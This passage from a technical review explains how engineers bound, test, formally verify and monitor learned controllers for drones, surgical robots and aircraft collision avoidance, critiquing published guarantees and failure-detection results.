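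This result agrees with the guarantee but can't confirm it, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The experiment also avoided most of the problems of learned perception, because the steering rules contained no neural network and the drone had no sensor for detecting obstacles. Instead, a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated the distances that a depth sensor would have measured.

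The bound can also work for neural networks. In a simulated test of a robot arm, Majumdar and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 objects and obtained a guarantee that it would pick up new objects at least 70.6% of the time. The network picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same kind of network trained without the KL term picked up 78.0% and had no guarantee.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) used a neural network to fly a simulated drone through a tunnel full of cylinders. The network receives a depth map and chooses one of 25 short flight paths. Because a network has so many weights, the KL divergence can easily become large enough to make the bound useless. To keep it small, they first trained on a separate set of environments and drew a number of networks from the result. The final training changed only how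 often the drone used each of these networks.

| Training environments | Guaranteed maximum cost | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% |

The additional environments tightened the guarantee without making the drone fly better. Veer and Majumdar interpret the last row as a guarantee that the drone will get through 78.45% of new obstacle courses on average. But a collision t seconds into a 12-second flight has a cost of 1 − t/12, so a crash halfway through has a cost of only 0.5. If every crash happened halfway, an average cost of 21.55% would mean that 43% of flights ended in a crash. The 78.45% is therefore closer to the average share of the course that the drone completes than to the share of flights without a collision.

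PAC-Bayes bounds also limit only the average failure rate across environments. If 5% of delivery sites had an overhead cable and a drone hit every cable, its average failure rate could still be 5%. A surgical policy could likewise have a low average failure rate yet fail for every patient with an unusual arrangement of ducts.

### Searching for rare failures

If engineers suspect which conditions cause failures, they can simulate those conditions more often and correct the estimate afterwards. This is called importance sampling. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of a drone's flights, the drone crashes in 2% of gusty flights, and it never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.02%. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, about 100 flights would be gusty and about two would crash, too few for a precise estimate.

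If half of the 10,000 simulations are gusty instead, about 100 flights crash. Gusts are now 50 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as one-fiftieth of a crash. The estimate is 100/50 divided by 10,000, or 0.02% as before. Its typical random error, however, falls from about 70% of the estimate to about 10%.

A wrong guess about which conditions cause crashes can ruin the estimate. If the drone also crashes in low sun on calm days but engineers simulate only gusts, they will never observe those crashes. Researchers therefore keep some ordinary conditions in the mixture. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The drone had to climb above 0.92 m within the first second, then stay between that height and 1.5 m until the five-second mark. Leaving this range counted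 as a failure, even if the drone did not crash.

With a million simulations, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for ordinary counting. A set of 100 million ordinary simulations gave an estimate of about 1.37% for the true rate. The improvement was small in absolute terms, partly because the failure rate was above 1%, so ordinary counting already had thousands of failures to work with. The benefit can be larger when failures are rarer, but it shrinks if the engineers' model of where failures occur is inaccurate. The controller was conventional, but the calculation uses only the conditions and outcomes of the runs, so engineers could apply it to a learned policy.

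Long tasks make the correction less reliable. If engineers alter the conditions at every step, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* allows, they must multiply the corrections for all the steps. Over 50 steps, corrections of 1.1 per step multiply to about 117, and corrections of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005. A few runs with large corrections can then largely determine the estimate.

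Engineers use other searches only to find failures. Corso and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers searched for sequences of small image changes that would make a vision-based aircraft taxiing system fail. Engineers can repair the weaknesses they find, but failing to find any does not show that the system is safe.

### When the tests differ from real use

These methods all require the test conditions to represent those of use, or engineers to know how the two differ. If a share s of real flights involves conditions that the tests left out, the overall failure rate is

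(1 − s) × failure rate in tested conditions + s × failure rate in untested conditions

*MAVEN* (2026) shows how much a policy's failure rate can differ inside and outside its training range. It tests simulated quadrotors that have lost part of their thrust. One policy, trained with varied flight properties, succeeded more than 96% of the time with thrust losses of up to 45%. At a larger loss, outside its training range, its success rate fell to 31%.

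Suppose a drone fails once in a million flights under tested conditions, but one flight in 10,000 involves an untested condition in which it fails 69% of the time. It will then fail about 70 times in a million flights. Nearly all the failures come from the untested condition, and millions more simulations of the tested conditions would not change that.

Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to allow for some difference between training and use. They trained a simulated ground robot among small obstacles and tested it among obstacles whose average radius was 11 cm larger. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% if the obstacles stayed the same and 80.3% if they could change by that much. The robot's estimated success rate among the larger obstacles was 91.8%.

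To use this extension, engineers must state in advance how much the new environments can differ from the training ones. The researchers could calculate this difference because they had written the formulas that generated both sets of obstacles. Nobody has such a formula for the streets where a drone might deliver parcels. If real use includes something that could never have appeared in training, the measured difference is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

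Aviation engineers try to make their simulations realistic by building encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft move when they are near each other. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, developers built one generation of these models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. There may be too few recordings of new kinds of aircraft, so developers rely on expert judgement for those. Corso and colleagues simulated simpler encounters, in which both aircraft flew in straight lines at random speeds and angles. Their 37% reduction is good evidence that risk-driven training can help, but the reduction in real airspace could be different.

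People may also not behave as a simulation assumes. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend. According to the same review, simulations suggest that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advice. If one crew failed to respond in a tenth of encounters, and the factor in those encounters fell to 8, the overall factor would drop from 62 to about 37. The effect can be worse if a crew does the opposite of what TCAS advises. Before a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advice.

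Surgical simulators must also model tissue, which is difficult. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a neural network as the simulator. The network generates video of what a dVRK robot would do under a policy's commands, and people judge from the video whether the task succeeded. The first version was trained only on recordings of successful tasks, and it often showed the robot succeeding when it would have failed. Its mean bias error, the average gap between simulated and real success rates, was 0.325, or about 33 percentage points. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced the error to 0.140.

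Both versions ranked policies similarly well, with ranking-mistake scores of 0.146 without the failures and 0.129 with them (lower is better). A developer could therefore use such a simulator to choose which policies to try on a real robot, but the remaining error of 14 percentage points is much too large for estimating rare failures.

Engineers can use real tests to check a simulator, but comparing failure rates is a weak check when failures are rare. For example, 100 real flights without a crash can't confirm a simulator's prediction of one crash in 10,000 flights, because that result would be about as likely if the true rate were one in 100,000. Engineers can learn more by comparing quantities they can measure on every flight, such as the distance at which the network first detects an obstacle and the number of frames it then misses in a row. If the simulator gets these wrong, its crash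 rate is probably wrong too. Even if they match, the simulator could still leave out a rare cause of crashes, such as the overloaded accelerometer on Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone.

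## Proving that a learned controller stays within safe limits

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a chosen range, whereas trials check only the inputs that come up in them. The engineer first states a property, such as "for every instrument position in this region, the network's speed command stays below this limit". A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

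### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network receives the position x of an instrument, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and outputs a speed y in millimetres per second:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The operation max(0, …), called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5 mm/s.

Interval arithmetic bounds the network's output for the whole range of x at once. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding their upper limits gives an upper bound of 2 mm/s on the speed, which is too high to prove the property. It doesn't disprove the property, because h₁ reaches its limit only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0, so the speed never reaches 2 mm/s.

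The verifier can split the range in half and recompute the bounds on each half. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. The two halves cover every position, which proves the property.

Splitting takes more computation as inputs are added. Cutting each input's range into quarters gives four pieces for one input but more than four billion for 16.

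### The violation rate

A yes-or-no answer is little help in comparing two imperfect policies. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, therefore defined a violation rate:

violation rate = volume of inputs that break the property / volume of all inputs the property covers

If the speed limit in the example were 0.8 mm/s, the network would exceed it at positions below 0.2 and above 0.8, a violation rate of 40%.

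Pore and colleagues call the rate an upper bound on the probability of breaking the property. That is true if all inputs are equally likely, but not in general. For example, an instrument that spent 90% of its time below 0.2 would break the limit at least 90% of the time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead computes bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, but engineers must know how likely the different inputs are.

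### Lifting fat off a simulated kidney

Pore and colleagues measured violation rates for policies that control a simulated da Vinci arm as it lifts fat off a kidney to expose a tumour. Each policy receives the positions of the instrument tip and its target, the distance between them and the state of the gripper, and moves the tip in 0.5 mm steps. The researchers drew a safe workspace for each phase of the task and turned its boundaries into 11 properties.

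The policies were trained by reinforcement learning. Some lost reward whenever the tip left the workspace or the arm touched an organ, while others lost reward for crossing only some of these boundaries.

| Boundaries with a penalty in training | Highest violation rate, penalised boundaries | Highest violation rate, other boundaries | Average over all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 24.4% | none left | 3.1% |
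| None | none | 91.4% | 27.0% |
| First three | 0% | 100% | 14.5% |
| Next three | 14.3% | 100% | 19.7% |
| Last five | 1.6% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

The full penalty cut the average violation rate from 27.0% to 3.1%. It hardly affected task performance, since both policies exposed about the same share of the tumour. Most of the remaining violations were at the boundary next to the spine. In 1,000 simulated runs, the policy rarely reached a state where it would violate a safety property.

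Policies penalized for crossing only some boundaries mostly respected those boundaries but crossed others, in two cases for every input the property covers. Pore and colleagues write that these policies never violated the properties they were trained on, but their results include two exceptions, the 14.3% and 1.6% in the table. They suggest that a policy may compensate for avoiding one boundary by crossing another. An engineer therefore can't count on a policy to respect a boundary that was left out of its training.

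About halfway through training, the fully penalised policy had an average violation rate of 39.3%, higher than that of the finished policy trained without a penalty. A verification result applies only to the weights analysed, so engineers have to repeat the analysis after any retraining.

### Steering through a simulated colon

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used verification to choose among trained policies. Their simulator combined SOFA, which models soft tissue, with the Unity 3D engine. A capsule with a camera moved forward through the colon at 3 mm/s while the policy steered it up, down, left or right, or kept it straight.

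To make the proofs manageable, the researchers reduced each camera image to a 4 × 4 grid of average brightness. Colon wall close to the camera looks bright, so the policy must not steer toward a bright edge. Each of the four properties applies this rule to images where the squares along one edge have a brightness of 0.8 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other square is above 0.6.

The researchers verified 300 policies from standard training and 300 from constrained training, which limits how much the capsule touches the wall.

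| Bright edge | Standard policies that break the property | Constrained policies that break the property |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 300 | 221 |
| Bottom | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that meet all four | 0 | 3 |

Policies from both training methods reached the end of all four simulated colons every time, so success rates alone would not have revealed these violations. In one counterexample, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 switched a policy from a safe action to an unsafe one.

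Choosing three policies out of 300 doesn't weaken the result, because a proof is equally valid however many other policies failed. By contrast, if engineers pick the policy with the best test score out of 300, part of its lead is probably luck.

Corsi and colleagues call the three policies "entirely safe", but they are safe only with respect to the four properties. Those properties don't cover an edge with a brightness of 0.7 or an image with two bright edges at once, and they don't prevent the capsule from running into a wall straight ahead. The constrained training allowed an average of up to 500 time steps of wall contact per run, so a policy could meet all four properties and still rub against the colon.

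### Collision avoidance: from single outputs to whole encounters

The networks that researchers have verified most often belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is part of ACAS X, the family designed to succeed TCAS. ACAS Xu uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to advise a weak turn of 1.5 degrees a second, a strong turn of 3 degrees a second, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). Engineers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, too large for much aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and about 13,000 weights.

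*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier and tested it on these networks. A ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier chooses one of these cases for every node, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex therefore starts from a trial solution that may break some ReLU rules, repairs it step by step, and splits a node into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. The researchers also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

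The researchers checked ten properties, each about a single output of a network. Two of them forbid the output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but they later judged that behaviour acceptable. A further counterexample showed a real disagreement with the table, which was to be corrected by retraining. One proof took about 50 hours for a single network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) allowed verifiers only 116 seconds for each of these properties.

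A correct turn at one moment doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other, because the turn may come too late or the next advice may reverse it. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), there was no proof that the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position. Bak and Tran showed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) that no such proof is possible, because the networks sometimes steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision.

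The researchers started from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other. They then calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept only the positions where the network would have given the advice that led there, and repeated this until no possible earlier positions remained or the path reached the edge of the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid. When they found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

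The assumptions favoured the networks: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and another aircraft that flew straight. Even so, the search usually found a collision within a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. The two angles mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

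Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the relative height was constant, and fewer than one per ten batches when it was changing. The simulated collisions all involved very fast intruders, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at less than half their speed.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), speeds that few drones reach. The proof also applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid. They found another collision using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

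Closed-loop proofs have succeeded on simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. The accepted versions of ACAS X use numeric tables, and the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues still describes compressing such tables into neural networks as research.

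Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a comparison that found no verification tool both scalable and complete (always able to reach an answer). Working with the same two open-source systems, they instead ran a network on every entry in the original table and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the software checks these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and network and corrections together took up nearly a thousand times less space than the horizontal table.

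This guarantees agreement with the table at its grid points, but not between them. It also doesn't show that the table's advice is safe. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS X tables cover up to 10,000 times as many situations.

### Camera images and real bodies

The proofs so far concern networks with no more than 16 inputs, while a colour image of 640 × 480 pixels has 921,600. Another difficulty is that nobody can write "the common bile duct is in view" as a range of pixel values, although an engineer can write "the tip is within 2 mm of the boundary" as a range of positions.

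For images, researchers often verify local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer for one particular image stays the same as long as every pixel changes by less than a set amount. This can rule out some adversarial inputs, but it doesn't cover the next image, or smoke, which changes many pixels by large amounts. Shrinking the image to a 4 × 4 grid avoids the problem but loses detail, so a bright reflection and a nearby wall can produce the same 16 numbers.

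A proof about a policy can allow for perception errors if engineers know how large the errors can get. Suppose a policy must not move toward an organ when the tip is within 2 mm of it, and the estimated distance can be wrong by up to 3 mm. The engineers then have to prove that the policy won't move toward the organ at any estimated distance up to 5 mm. According to Bak and Tran, one analysis of HorizontalCAS can include sensor uncertainty, inexact turns and pilot delay in this way. But the 3 mm limit has to come from measurements, and the proof no longer applies if blood on the lens increases the error to 6 mm.

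Pore and colleagues' proofs would still hold on a real robot in the narrow sense that the same weights give the same outputs for the same inputs. But the connection between those outputs and harm may differ. The researchers drew the workspace around one simulated anatomy and assumed that preoperative scans gave the organs' positions. In a patient, the organs shift with each breath, and a real arm may not move exactly 0.5 mm when commanded to. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that statistical guarantees work better for complex systems, though they depend on the conditions sampled.

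A proof about a network may also not hold on the computer that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that rounding can decide whether an input very close to a limit counts as a violation. A flipped bit in a stored weight is a larger problem, because the proof covered only the original weights.

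### Larger networks

Newer verifiers have made the most progress in handling larger networks. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, bounds each node with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so it keeps track of how the nodes depend on the same input. In the tiny network above, h₁ is never more than x, and h₂ equals 1 − x. Adding them shows, without any splitting, that y never exceeds x + (1 − x) = 1, its true maximum. When the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into pieces and works on many of them at once on a graphics processor.

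α,β-CROWN supports convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and transformers, the design behind large language models. The 2026 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Entering a benchmark doesn't mean solving all of it, and a verifier can handle a large network more easily when the property covers only tiny changes to one image. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

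Recent surgical policies are even harder to prove safe. The diffusion policy in the rabbit operations builds each plan from random numbers, so a proof would have to cover every random start, every camera image the robot might receive, and the tissue's movement in response to the robot.

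## Monitors that detect failure and hand over control

Engineers can't yet prove much about the largest robot policies, so they often add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a network while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A monitor can shorten a mistake if the machine or a person responds usefully to the alarm, but it doesn't make the network more accurate.

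### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A monitor scores how unusual the current input or behaviour is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops, retreats, switches to a conventional controller or hands control to a person.

Suppose the highest score is usually between 20 and 60 in a successful run and between 50 and 90 in a failed one. A threshold of 50 catches nearly every failure but also interrupts some successful runs (false alarms). A threshold of 60 avoids most false alarms but misses some failures. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a score that overlaps less between successful and failed runs.

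Small error rates also add up because a monitor checks many times during a task. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 171-step task like the longest rabbit operation would have a 16% chance of at least one false alarm. Error rates per run are therefore more informative than error rates per check.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* (Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that could pause a simulated robot arm for another look or switch to a conventional planner. The arm opened drawers and sorted objects while the researchers changed the lighting, textures and sensors or hid part of the scene. The policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of these altered runs. Adding the monitor raised this to 77.2%, with 11.5 interventions per run. A more aggressive threshold led to more successes and fewer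 collisions, but also to 21.6 interventions per run.

Those interventions were automatic. If a surgeon had to respond to each one, even 11.5 per task might take more effort than doing the task by hand. Some of the remaining unwanted contacts happened during a pause or while the conventional planner was in control, so intervening does not always prevent contact.

### How FoMo-FD scores a surgical robot

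*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* describes FoMo-FD, a monitor that learns what normal execution looks like from successful demonstrations alone. One operator performed all the demonstrations, 250 for each simulated task and 100 for each task on a real dVRK.

An image network condenses each camera image into a grid of numbers. FoMo-FD takes the next four movement commands and the grids from four recent images, and learns what the image normally looks like after those commands. It uses flow matching, which means learning to turn random noise gradually into the grid that actually followed.

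To score a run, the software turns the grid from the latest image back into noise. The result resembles ordinary random noise if the robot's movements had their normal effect, but contains some unusually large numbers if the arm pulled and the tissue didn't move. The score is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the result.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a small number of successful runs. Engineers record the highest score in each of N runs and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. If they accept a false-alarm probability of α, the threshold is the peak in position

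(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The researchers used 19 runs and an α of 5%. With the peaks in ascending order, the threshold is the one at position 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the highest. If a new successful run is statistically indistinguishable from the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has at most a one-in-20 chance of exceeding the threshold.

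This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Calibration used no failed runs, so it can't show how many failures would exceed the threshold. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the same guarantee and catch about 5% of failures.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs engineers might have collected. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, point out that many individual monitors calibrated this way can exceed their target false-alarm rate. With 19 runs, the true rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change, for example if a new patient's tissue looks different from the tissue in the calibration runs.

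### What FoMo-FD caught

The researchers tested FoMo-FD on picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and on pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube) with a real dVRK. They used 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

| Monitor | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | On the instrument | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
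| FoMo-FD without movement commands | On the instrument | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Detector that looks for unusual single observations | On the instrument | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three copies of the policy | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model | On the instrument | 17.8% | 16.2% |

With the camera on the instrument, FoMo-FD detected 306 of the 320 failures and raised two false alarms out of a possible 80, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 8.7%. When the monitor was trained four times from different random starting points, it detected 93.4% of failures on average, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

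The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of failures. The policy failed on its own in 90 of the failed runs, and the researchers induced the other 230, for example by forcing the gripper open, shifting the tissue or adding blood droplets to the images. FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of the induced failures but only 87.8% of the natural ones. It did worst when the policy misaligned the ring with the post, detecting 13 of 20 cases. The 87.8% rate is the better guide to how well FoMo-FD would detect a policy's own mistakes.

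Sheng and colleagues noted that an instrument carrying a camera won't fit through the narrow tube used in keyhole surgery. A hospital might have only a more distant view. With the fixed camera, which gives such a view, FoMo-FD missed more than half of the failures. Adding the single-observation detector raised detection with that camera to 64.1%, still without a false alarm in the 80 successful runs.

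In the test, failed runs outnumbered successful ones by four to one, but a robot in regular use should fail much less often. If a policy failed in 100 of 10,000 tasks, the monitor would catch 88 of those failures at its detection rate for natural failures. A 2.5% false-alarm rate on the 9,900 successful tasks would produce about 248 false alarms, so roughly three in four alarms would be false.

### How late the alarm comes

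FoMo-FD raised its alarm an average of 0.98 s after a failure began, excluding the 14 failures that never triggered an alarm. In that time, an instrument moving at 5 mm/s, a speed chosen for illustration, would travel 4.9 mm, more than twice the 2 mm clearance in the earlier surgical example.

The simulations ran at about a fifth of real speed, which makes their delays hard to convert into distances. For the two tasks on the real robot, the delays averaged about 0.86 s, or 4.3 mm at the same speed. They varied greatly between failures. The alarm came 0.07 s after the robot lost its grip on tissue, but took 1.70 s when the researchers froze the camera images. The researchers suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for a frozen camera, since software can test whether the images have stopped changing.

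FoMo-FD has no recovery step, so after an alarm the robot still needs a safe state or a person to take over.

### Bad scans and clumsy gestures

Some monitors check the network's input instead of the robot's behaviour, so they can in principle act before a wrong output reaches the arm. Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023) built such a monitor for a robot that guides an injection needle to the retina (*Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*). A probe in the needle takes depth scans with light, and a network uses them to estimate the distance to the retina.

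The detector measures how far a scan's features are from the average of 334 normal scans, accounting for how the features usually vary together. The researchers tested it on recordings from an eye removed from a pig and corrupted up to 90% of the scans. After the detector rejected suspicious scans, the distance error on the remaining scans stayed almost constant. Rejecting scans based on the distance network's own uncertainty gave worse results than rejecting none, which is further evidence that a network's confidence is a poor warning of failure.

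Another detector, trained on artificial corruptions, did equally well when the test included the same kinds. It did much worse on a test of 258 scans with real corruption and 258 normal ones. Engineers who train a monitor on the failures they can think of may therefore overestimate how well it will detect others.

The distance test was easier than surgery in one way, because the percentage of corrupted scans was known. If 30% were corrupted, each detector rejected the 30% with the highest scores. A robot in surgery wouldn't know what percentage to reject. The study also didn't test what the robot should do after rejecting a scan. Without a distance reading, it would have to wait or withdraw the needle, and the eye could move in the meantime.

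Earlier monitors used the positions and speeds of the instruments. In *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022) compared short stretches of motion with normal examples of the same gesture, using recordings of surgeons suturing and passing needles on a bench-top model. They report F1 scores (the same formula as the Dice coefficient) of 0.94 to 0.95 for networks that compare pairs of movements, against 0.86 to 0.87 for networks that classify one movement alone.

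These overall scores are identical to the scores for a single gesture, pulling the suture. The paired networks scored 0.87 to 0.93 on the other four gestures, so their typical score was probably nearer 0.9. About 42% of the recorded gestures contained an error, and the monitor needed labelled examples of these errors. People made the errors, and many were inefficiencies such as repeated attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect dangerous mistakes by a learned policy.

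### Predicting a drone's collision

A drone's collision monitor has to raise its alarm early enough for the drone to stop. Farid and colleagues trained one for a small drone that used a neural network and depth images to choose its path among obstacles. Twenty times a second, the monitor used the four latest images to predict whether the flight would end in a collision. An alarm made the drone stop and land. Since stopping took about 0.5 s, the prediction had to come at least ten images before the collision.

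The researchers used PAC-Bayes theory to limit the monitor's total error, the share of flights with a missed collision or a false alarm. They flew the real drone 15 times in each of two settings. In the harder one, they hid additional obstacles behind the visible ones.

| Setting | Collisions without the monitor, simulated | Guaranteed maximum error | Observed error, real flights | Collisions predicted | False alarms | Missed |
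|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 6.7% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 13.3% | 9 | 2 | 0 |

After each alarm, the researchers repeated the flight without the monitor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The monitor predicted all 11 collisions, but a sample this small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 24%.

A limit on total error can be misleading when collisions are rare. If 1% of flights ended in a collision, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a total error of only 1% but would prevent no collisions. Farid and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which, if at least 87.5% of runs succeed, the monitor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure, even with unlimited data. They therefore also derived separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, so engineers can give missed failures more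 weight.

As in Majumdar and colleagues' drone test, a motion-capture system located the obstacles, and a computer generated the depth images from their positions. So the guarantee doesn't cover a real camera's errors.

A fleet operator can also look for trouble across several flights. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, compared a drone's performance in a new place with the performance guaranteed from training. Their detector reported a distribution shift if the results were significantly worse, sometimes after only a handful of flights. It ignored changes that didn't affect performance, such as a different wall colour for a drone that uses only depth. A detected shift can justify grounding the fleet in a windy district, but it comes too late for the first drones that fly there because the detector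 needs results from completed flights.

### Checking an emergency landing site

Emergency landing is one way to reduce the risk to people below a drone. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) compared monitors for a neural network used to choose the landing site. The network labels a reduced-size image taken from about 50 m up, and conventional software uses the labels to find areas away from roads, cars and buildings. A monitor then checks these sites, starting with the best. If it rejects them all, the drone shuts off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

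The simplest monitor runs the same network on a full-resolution image of the proposed site. The researchers tried two additions. One treats a pixel as unsafe if the network scores a safe class, such as tree, and an unsafe one, such as road, almost equally. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the analysis ten times with random parts of the network switched off and treats variation between the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

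| Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites wrongly rejected | Added time per image | Gain in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 81.6% | 10.5% | 2.1 s | 0.144 |
| With cautious treatment of uncertain pixels | 89.6% | 18.7% | 2.5 s | 0.122 |
| With Monte-Carlo dropout | 81.6% | 10.7% | 34.5 s | 0.148 |

The cautious version rejected more unsafe sites but improved safety less, because it more often discarded a good site and left the drone to use a worse one or its parachute. An engineer who looked only at the share of unsafe sites rejected would choose the wrong monitor. Monte-Carlo dropout added a delay of more than half a minute and almost no benefit, perhaps because the network had only two layers that could switch parts off.

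With the settings unchanged, image corruption shifted the balance between accepting unsafe sites and rejecting safe ones. In artificial fog, the full-resolution check rejected only 65.7% of unsafe sites. With motion blur, it rejected 94.1% of unsafe sites but also 50.5% of safe ones. The check also uses the same network that proposed the site, so it can repeat that network's mistakes. Guerin and colleagues conclude that existing monitors are not robust enough to ensure safety.

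The test contained only 70 images, and the researchers counted a site with people in it as acceptable because the drone would come down under a parachute. The 81.6% therefore doesn't show how often the monitor would prevent a drone from landing on someone.

### How long people take to take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from car drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of these measurements, gives an average of 2.72 s, with averages in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Grabbing a steering wheel takes less time than understanding a situation, so the averages probably differ partly because researchers counted different things as taking over.

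*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which drivers given five seconds to take over reacted faster than drivers given seven, but drove worse. In another experiment, drivers responded more slowly when an explanation came at the same time as the request.

Gundappa and colleagues designed a takeover request for drone operators that allows 17 seconds, with 10 for the request and up to 7 for the response. These are design values, not measured takeover times. In their example, strong wind makes a drone unstable at high altitude while its camera shows a mountain ahead. An operator who looks only at the video might climb to avoid the mountain and make the instability worse.

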